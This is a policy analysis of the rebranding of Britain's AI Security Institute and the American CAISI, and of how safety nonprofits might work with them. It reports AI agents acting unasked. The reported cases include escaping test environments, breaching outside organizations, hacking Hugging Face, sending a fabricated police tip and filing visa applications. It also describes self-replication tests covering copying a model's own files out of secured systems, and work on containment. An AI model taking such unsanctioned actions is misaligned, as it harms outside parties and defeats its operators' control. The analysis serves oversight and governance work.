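# How Independent AI Safety Organizations Can Respond to the Security Turn of Government AI Institutes

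## How the British and American AI safety institutes turned toward security

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI systems and advises the state on the dangers they pose. Britain and the United States each founded one in November 2023. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name and directed its staff toward national security, meaning weapons, cyberattack, crime and foreign competition. Nonprofits and charitable funders that work on catastrophic AI risks then had to judge how much of the work they care about would continue inside government, and what to do about the rest.

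### The founding aims

Britain moved first. The Foundation Model Taskforce, a government unit at work since April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). A year later AISI described its mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". By then its staff had evaluated 16 models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies taking part. Staff used automated question sets to get a quick reading of a model's abilities, and specialists in a particular threat then probed it by hand. In "uplift" studies, which resemble clinical trials, staff measured whether novices did better at a potentially harmful task with the model's help. The evaluations covered topics including cyberattack,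 chemical and biological misuse, models' ability to act on their own, and effects on society. AISI never certified a model as safe, and it withheld results that contained sensitive material.

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the institute first aimed to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring outside organizations together in a consortium. The two institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 and ran several joint tests that year.

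Neither institute could order a company to do anything. The safety commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were voluntary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) recounts that leading American developers also promised voluntarily to share details of their models with the new institute. The only compulsory element in Washington was a requirement outside the institute, in Biden's 2023 executive order, that developers of the very largest models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The British government meant to go further. In a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, it repeated a manifesto promise of binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", and it planned to give AISI a statutory footing. This would put the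 institute's mandate in law, where only the legislature could remove it, whereas ministers can rename or redirect an office that they created.

### Three new names

On February 14, 2025, Britain's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the AI Security Institute. In his speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but acknowledged that prosperity depended on mitigating AI's risks. In the accompanying government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change" and announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

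Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation on February 24 in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. The same day, he assured MPs that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

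On June 3, 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". His department gave the center six duties. It would help industry write voluntary standards, sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, and compare American systems with those of adversaries. It would also search adversaries' systems for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave, and coordinate its testing with defense and intelligence agencies. Finally, it would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it may oppose nonprofits that lobby for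 strict European rules.

The center got its third name in autumn 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By October 12 the press was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, for example in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The duties listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Because the office has had three names in three years, "the American center" is a simpler label.

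### What the governments dropped, kept and left unclear

Kyle wrote that AISI would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech" and left those subjects to other programs in his department. Lutnick announced no such exclusion, though bias is absent from the six duties. About a year later, NIST relaunched its consortium without "safety" in the title but kept a task group on bias alongside one on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. An organization concerned with mass-casualty harm loses little from either decision.

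Both institutes kept chemical and biological weapons and cyberattack among their priorities. AISI had tested for them before the renaming, and Lutnick's department told the American center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Voluntary testing also continued. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that in 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release, and renegotiated older ones to fit Lutnick's directives.

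The status of loss of control was unclear. The term means harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions. In 2024 AISI's staff had wanted to measure whether models "might resist human control", but the February 2025 press release omitted the idea. Ten days later, in the last paragraph of his letter, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves". He assigned no team or partner to these risks, whereas criminal misuse had both.

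The American text had even less on loss of control, which none of its six duties covered. The nearest phrase, "covert, malicious behavior", concerned adversaries' systems. The word "demonstrable" also suggested a focus on other risks, since in mid-2025 the case for worrying about loss of control rested largely on forecasts and laboratory experiments. But the words "such as" left the list of risks open, so it could still include loss of control.

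Observers drew opposite conclusions from these texts. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published on the website of the Washington policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the American change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's reading has held up for weapons and cyberattack, where the hazards and the voluntary method are the same. Carvao's reading was more accurate on loss of control in 2025, though events in 2026 have weakened it.

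### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse requires a person who intends harm. In early December 2026, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that attackers had recently used AI in cyberattacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

Loss of control can happen without anyone trying to misuse a model. On July 18, 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody caught it for 72 days. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* describes the case. In it, the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorized actions by AI agents in training or testing, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. About half the incidents reached an outside party.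 He puts the true number above 80, though that is his own tally and his firm works in security.

These incidents brought loss of control into the American center's work without any change to its listed duties. On October 16, 2026, the center, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. They defined an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies count an agent hijacked by an attacker's planted text as instructed, so whether an incident is misuse or loss of control depends on who gave the agent its instructions.

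According to Inc. Russia (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter of November 29 that researchers have no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would keep more powerful systems under control. AISI's present mission, a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", is broad enough to cover this problem, but the American institute's duties would cover it only if read generously.

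The distinction matters because the two dangers call for different tests. AISI reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, had broken through a simulated company network in just over five hours without human help. That is strong evidence of what the model can do when asked to attack, but finding out whether it would attack unasked requires observing it at ordinary work, often inside the company that built it. The AISI letter, as Inc. Russia summarized it, described companies using their strongest models internally for months before release, and some models may never reach the market. Pre-deployment evaluation, or testing before public release, can therefore come too late for that danger. A nonprofit that accepts "security" as a condition of cooperation needs to know whether the word covers what models do unasked.

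### The five functions

Catastrophic-risk governance is the work of preventing mass-casualty or irreversible harm from AI. It divides into five functions.

- Measuring danger is finding out what a model can do and what it tends to do. AISI's uplift studies are an example.
- Publishing findings puts the results where outsiders can check them. In April 2026 the American center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and NIST announced the results.
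- Setting standards is agreeing in advance on what is acceptable. At Seoul, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models, the most capable of their time, should not have certain abilities without suitable mitigations. Evading human oversight was on the list.
- Handling incidents is learning of an event, limiting the damage and warning the victims. According to the TechRadar column, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, which is the kind of delay this function exists to prevent.
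- Compelling developers is making companies act whether or not they wish to. Britain's promised binding requirements would have done so.

| Function | Late 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring danger | AISI and the American institute, by agreement with companies; a few independent evaluators | The same bodies, still by agreement |
| Publishing findings | Both institutes, minus sensitive results; independent evaluators | AISI and independent evaluators; the American center had stopped releasing its research by November |
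| Setting standards | NIST and AISI, with other governments; all voluntary | NIST and the American center; AISI, with drafts due; all voluntary |
| Handling incidents | No dedicated body in either country | The American center and the NSA, for voluntary reports; California, for compulsory ones |
| Compelling developers | The US Commerce Department, for reports on the largest models only | Neither institute; California and the European Commission, under their own laws |

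Government testing of AI models may also be becoming less public. Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that provides for a government preview of powerful new models lasting up to 30 days, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. A summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* lists classified benchmarking among the order's provisions, though the summary was machine-written and no editor had reviewed it. Officials can use classified results, but outsiders cannot check them.

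Federal measures are even less binding. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that AI companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" in the White House accord of September 2026, but the standards are voluntary. Reporting control incidents to the American center is also voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

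### The organizations outside government, and their options

Independent evaluators test models or investigate incidents from outside both government and the AI companies. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own. Auditors do the narrower job of checking whether a company keeps to a stated standard. Policy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Federation of American Scientists draft proposals and lobby for them. Much of the money for these organizations comes from a few philanthropies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

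These organizations have four broad options. They can work with the institutes on security, as the nonprofit OpenMined did when it signed a research agreement with the American center. They can pay for evaluators outside government, at the risk of crowding out, where private provision weakens the government's reason to do the job itself. They can support American states, whose laws Congress could preempt, or foreign bodies such as the European AI Office. Finally, they can press for a legal mandate, which Congress has begun to consider. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write the American center into statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). These options can be compared by which of the five functions each would keep going, and for which kind of danger.

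## Working with Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the easier of the two renamed institutes for nonprofits worried about catastrophe to work with. It is the world's best-funded government AI body, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It funds research on loss of control and gives away its testing software. If cooperation on security terms fails in Britain, it is unlikely to succeed in Washington, where the American center's listed duties are narrower.

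The case for cooperation rests on three premises:

- AISI's work on catastrophic risk survived the change of name in February 2025.
- The language of security is broad enough to cover loss of control as well as misuse by criminals and hostile states.
- Cooperation brings outside groups access and money that charities cannot supply alone.

If all three are true, a nonprofit gives up little by describing its work as security. But any one of them could be false while the others hold. For instance, AISI could stay interested in catastrophic risks but lose access to the models it needs to test.

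### How outside groups work with AISI

The Alignment Project is AISI's largest grant program for outside researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. The fund stood at £15 million when it opened in July 2025, according to its entry in the government's grants listing, and AISI now puts it at more than £27 million. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. They also include Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, private funders that might otherwise have paid for such research on their own.

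Grants usually run from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing time and expert advice. By February 2026 the fund supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. It wrote that its money only increases the number of approved projects the fund can afford and does not influence how AISI selects them. A philanthropy that joins on the same terms avoids the cost of finding and vetting researchers but gives up the choice of what to fund.

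AISI also shares Inspect, an open-source program its staff wrote for testing AI models. A tester supplies the tasks, a procedure for putting them to a model and a rule for scoring the results, and Inspect can then run the same test on many different models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Using Inspect may be the safest form of cooperation for a small nonprofit, because it needs no contract and people could keep the code they already have even if a minister lost interest and stopped paying for improvements.

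Some nonprofits build tests with AISI. Redwood Research, a California nonprofit, studies how to contain AI models that may be working against their operators. It helped AISI develop ControlArena, a set of simulated workplaces for testing containment methods.

People also move between the institute and the wider field. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical staff into government for less than the private sector pays. But AISI recruits from the same small pool of specialists as independent evaluators, so a nonprofit that partners with it may lose staff to it.

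### Did the work on catastrophe survive?

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that AISI's remit before the renaming included "the risk of AI becoming autonomous" and the effectiveness of safety measures. Kyle had promised continuity, and AISI's chairman, Ian Hogarth, went further, claiming that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security", according to Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. AISI's publications since then are a better guide to its focus than either assurance.

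In April 2025, two months after the renaming, AISI's researchers released RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication. A model that could copy itself to new computers and keep running there would be hard to shut down. RepliBench divides this ability into steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's own files out of a secured system, and continuing to run on the new machine. The researchers tested five models on 20 groups of tasks. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the groups, but on only nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The researchers concluded that no model they tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that the abilities were improving quickly. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025 put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 5% for models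 from 2023 and about 60% for the best models of 2025.

Those figures are now old, and they come from simulated settings that are easier than the real internet. They also measure only what a model can do when told to. In August 2026 AISI published evidence about what models do without being told. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about one run in twelve. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* connected AISI's post on this "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The post followed Anthropic's admission that its agents had escaped their test environments and breached outside organizations. The rate doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because it depends on the tasks and on how much freedom the testers gave the model. But studying loss of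 control requires this kind of observation, and an institute interested only in criminals and hostile states would have had less reason to publish it.

AISI has also continued its research on misuse. It has compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of the leading closed models. According to AISI, recent open models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI also published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, a subject that does not fit neatly under national security.

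The first premise therefore looks sound. Published sources don't show how AISI divides its staff between misuse and loss of control, so the balance may have shifted even though AISI still works on both.

### Does "security" cover loss of control?

There is a simple argument that preventing loss of control is part of a security agency's job. An AI agent that breaks into a government network does the same damage whether a criminal sent it or it acted unasked. Either way, the network's owner has to detect it, stop it and repair the harm. A security agency that ignored agents acting on their own would leave a gap in the country's defenses.

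British officials have made versions of this argument themselves. The grants listing for the Alignment Project warns that without progress, future AI systems could be "operating in ways we cannot fully understand or control", with consequences for "global safety and security". In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited an OpenAI agent's breach of Australian government defenses as a reason to strengthen Britain's, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. Later that month the government budgeted £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Britain had lacked a body to handle such incidents, and the government is now funding one as a security measure.

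On November 29, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter doubting existing safeguards. They wrote that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models had brought "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham had AISI publish the letter and told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime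 Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

A serious objection to relying on security language is that security agencies are used to dealing with the effects of attacks, so they may pay for stronger networks and faster repairs while neglecting why a model acts against instructions in the first place. The October budget gives this worry some support. Besides money for AISI, it included £154 million for cyber defenses, and none of its announced items was specifically for alignment research. The Alignment Project has also closed to applicants. In February 2026 Capacity reported that a second round of grants was due later in the year, but by August AISI was telling researchers in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it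 expected to offer other academic grants.

The term "security" has proved broad enough to cover loss of control, but it does not guarantee funding for work on the causes of that problem. A nonprofit can cite the government's own statements to argue for that funding.

### What outsiders gain from cooperation

AISI has more money than most charities in this field could raise. The October budget gave it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. A charity could have more effect by helping AISI use this money well than by spending the same amount alone. But a government that can add £120 million may not need a charity's contribution, and the charity's money might do more in areas the government will not fund.

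AISI tests some of the most capable models before their public release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but this access is for AISI's own staff. The Alignment Project offers its researchers money, computing time and advice, but its published terms do not promise them access to unreleased models. Outside groups benefit indirectly when AISI publishes its findings or when its staff use a test that a group designed. An evaluator that wants to examine unreleased models itself still has to reach an agreement with each company.

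Cavanaugh and Camilleri doubt that AISI should give grants at all. They argue that its technical staff are its most valuable asset and that becoming a research funder would risk overstretching them. They would rather see AISI research neglected problems, such as how to verify what AI developers are doing and how to trace the actions of AI agents, and support a British industry of firms that test AI. Their concern about staff time is reasonable, but it applies less to a fund with outside advisers and money. Philanthropies could reduce the burden further by paying for grant administration, leaving AISI's scientists to judge the proposals.

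The third premise is therefore only partly true. Cooperation brings money and influence over what AISI studies, but not direct access to the models.

### What the critics objected to

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, responded to the renaming with an objection that bears on catastrophic risk. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was worried about AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory at a time when AI companies were moving into military work. She argued that the most capable models have weaknesses that are hard to patch, and that adversaries could extract sensitive data from them. With only "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security, these systems might be cleared for military use before they were ready. The AI Now Institute wanted safety evaluation that was independent and "insulated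 from industry partnerships".

AISI's record partly answers the concern that it has been captured. It gives no model formal clearance, and its August 2026 post embarrassed a company whose goodwill it depends on. However, government spokespeople cite its tests as reassurance. When reporters asked in September about AISI's lack of access to one model, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model before release, but did not describe what the test had found.

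AISI does not meet AI Now's standard of insulation. It depends on AI companies for early access to their models, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, help fund the Alignment Project. OpenAI's promise not to influence the choice of projects addresses the grants, but not the worry that AISI might soften a report to keep its access. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but outsiders could not easily detect it because AISI also withholds sensitive results for legitimate reasons. This difficulty is the best argument for keeping some evaluators outside government even while working with AISI.

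Other critics objected that AISI would no longer work on bias. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical considerations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, feared that no one would take up the harms AISI was dropping. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and to AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

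In its defense, the government told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". This is hard to reconcile with the founding promises. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, said the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. The critics were right that the government had narrowed its commitment.

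Still, their objections are mostly about harms other than catastrophe. A biased welfare system can ruin many lives, and an organization focused on preventing discrimination now has much less reason to work with AISI.

Dudfield's complaint about transparency is the exception. He argued that security and transparency reinforce each other, and that if a government stops asking what data companies use to train their models, it leaves those decisions to the companies. Training data also affects a model's dangerous abilities, including what it knows about biological weapons, so catastrophic-risk groups have their own reason to join Full Fact in asking for disclosure.

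### What AISI cannot do

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners without letting AISI test it first, although it had given similar American organizations access. According to ITPro, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

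Later that month it emerged that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said this was the administration's policy for every new frontier model. The British government lobbied against it, and AISI regained access 17 days after the request became public.

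The interruption lasted only seventeen days, but it showed that AISI depends on Washington as well as on the companies. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was still confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

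British ministers can redirect AISI just as easily, as Kyle did without a vote in Parliament. Burnham made loss of control a higher priority in the same way, with a letter and a speech. A successor who found the subject alarmist could lower its priority again.

A law could fix both problems by requiring companies to give AISI access and by writing loss of control into its duties. It would still be hard to apply a British law to a model that its American developer never offered in Britain. On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) told another committee later that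 month that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By October he was promising to legislate "wherever necessary" on cyber defense. On November 30, however, the Prime Minister only asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with AISI. That day he promised to pass a bill that toughens cybersecurity rules for essential services, data centers and IT providers, but his announcement mentioned no duty on AI developers to submit their models for testing.

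Given these limits, a nonprofit that works with AISI should insist on the right to publish its own findings, including those that embarrass a company or a minister. It should also avoid relying on AISI for most of its income, so that it can keep working if the institute's priorities change. Funders have another reason to support groups that press for the statutory footing the government once promised, because an institute with a legal mandate would be a safer partner. It could report on a company without fear of losing access to that company's next model.

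## Working with the American center at the Commerce Department

A nonprofit that helps Britain's AISI can often read the institute's later findings, but this kind of access has become much harder to get in the United States. The American center has tested dozens of models, some before their release, but by August 2026 it had stopped publishing reports on how they performed. Trump had meanwhile moved the assessment of models' hacking ability to a classified process in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has the final say. An outside group can still help the center measure danger, but it may never learn what its help achieved.

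### What the center achieved on security terms

The center might not have survived the change of president. On Trump's first day back in office, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing recently hired staff, and nearly everyone at the institute was a recent hire. The mass firing did not happen. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* argues for keeping the institute because the government needs to know whether frontier models could cause catastrophe in the hands of malicious people, and rebuilding that ability elsewhere would be wasteful. This argument covers misuse but not models that act without being asked.

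The center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

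Developers often gave the center versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. Ordinary models refuse many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks for help with a weapon may learn nothing about what the model can do. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure those abilities, which would also be available to anyone who stole the model. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret information. Officials from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. A nonprofit might persuade a company to weaken a model's safeguards for a test, but it does not have secret weapons information to use in that test.

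The clearest example of the center working with an outside group is its research agreement with OpenMined, signed in March 2026. The two are developing ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential. When a government tests a company's model for dangerous abilities, the company doesn't want to hand over the model, and the government doesn't want to hand over its questions about weapons. If the methods work, both could keep their secrets and still trust the score. A method is also safer for a nonprofit to contribute than a judgment about a model, because other evaluators could use the method even if the center published nothing.

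That month the center also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, test AI models before agencies use them. This could give the center some of the influence that its voluntary agreements lack, because companies that want federal contracts have a reason to do well on the tests. But the agency did not answer when a reporter asked whether it would publish the assessments, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The agency was also circulating a draft contract clause that would let the government check models for "unsolicited ideological content" as well as safety. It is unclear whether the center's tests will cover ideology, and a nonprofit should ask before contributing to them.

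Even before the center stopped publishing, the public saw little of its testing. In early June 2026, NIST listed fewer than two dozen publications and announcements from the center, going back to the Biden years. They included two joint tests with Britain and two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's open models are easy to report on because the center needs no agreement with the developer and a poor result embarrasses a foreign rival. A company that gives the center access to an unreleased model is likely to want a say in what the center publishes.

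Outside groups once had a larger role. The 2024 consortium had more than 200 members, including universities, unions and nonprofits. Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, became the institute's head of AI safety, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Lutnick's department then made the center industry's main point of contact in government. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, saw this as a departure from the institute's earlier mission to work with academics and civil society. NIST has since relaunched the consortium, and the center has asked for public comment on its draft practices for automated testing. Both let outsiders advise the center, but that is a much smaller role than Christiano had.

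### Two lost directors and no more reports

The Associated Press described the center's decline in a story ABC News carried on November 8, 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. He was probably Chris Fall, whom NIST quoted as director when it announced the May agreements. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

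In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The White House did not respond to the news agency's specific questions about the center. The center did join two other agencies in October to publish the guidance on control incidents, but that guidance is general advice to companies, and outsiders cannot use it to find out whether a particular model is dangerous.

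The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company may have its own reasons for wanting a stronger federal tester, such as hoping that one will make state regulation seem unnecessary, but safety groups want the same thing. The small budget makes outside help more valuable, since a set of tests that cost a charity $1 million to build would equal a tenth of the center's yearly allocation. But a center this small could lose a whole line of research when a few specialists leave, and the charity's tests might then go unused.

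### The classified process under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. In Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he gave three agencies 60 days to create a secret way of judging how well AI models can hack. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build classified tests of models' cyber abilities.
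2. They set a threshold, also classified. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA director decides whether a particular model has reached the threshold.
4. The government asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", companies that run critical infrastructure and get the model early.

The fourth step follows the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* instead describes the 30 days as ending at public release. If the Federation is right, the government could see a model well over a month before the public does.

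Developers can decline to take part, but lawyers expect the process to matter. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary "in form" but stresses how much machinery the government is building. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and suggests the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

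Trump told the three agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, but he did not put Commerce in charge of any step. The center's staff may know more about testing commercial AI models than anyone else in government, yet they can only advise on the most consequential cyber test. Trump also told the agencies to consult the National Cyber Director, whose office later sought to delay AISI's access to new models.

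The process covers only cyber abilities, so it leaves out biological weapons. It also leaves out loss of control, since a test of hacking ability doesn't show whether a model would attack without being asked.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has to do

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office.

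The force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days from then to make its recommendations (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so they are due around February 12, 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that they must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation. The members will also consider whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. At their first meeting, they commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", which is a much clearer reference to loss of control than anything in the center's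 listed duties.

Clayton has made incidents a priority. In October he pointed to a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. He insisted that developers are responsible when their products hack someone, and said the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk (2026). On November 12 Michael told the members about progress on national standards for reporting, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. To set dates for carrying out September's voluntary White House Accord, members of the task force met on December 3 with companies that had signed it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

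This attention may produce real duties, but the force can only recommend them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress. Clayton expects the rules to develop through dialogue with companies, on the model of financial regulators such as the Federal Reserve. But the Federal Reserve can order a bank to change its conduct, and nobody in the federal government has that power over an AI lab.

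### Who can take part

A nonprofit has no defined role in the classified process. Agencies write the tests and judge the results, developers supply the models, and the trusted partners are infrastructure companies. The government hasn't published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a safety group cannot tell whether it would qualify.

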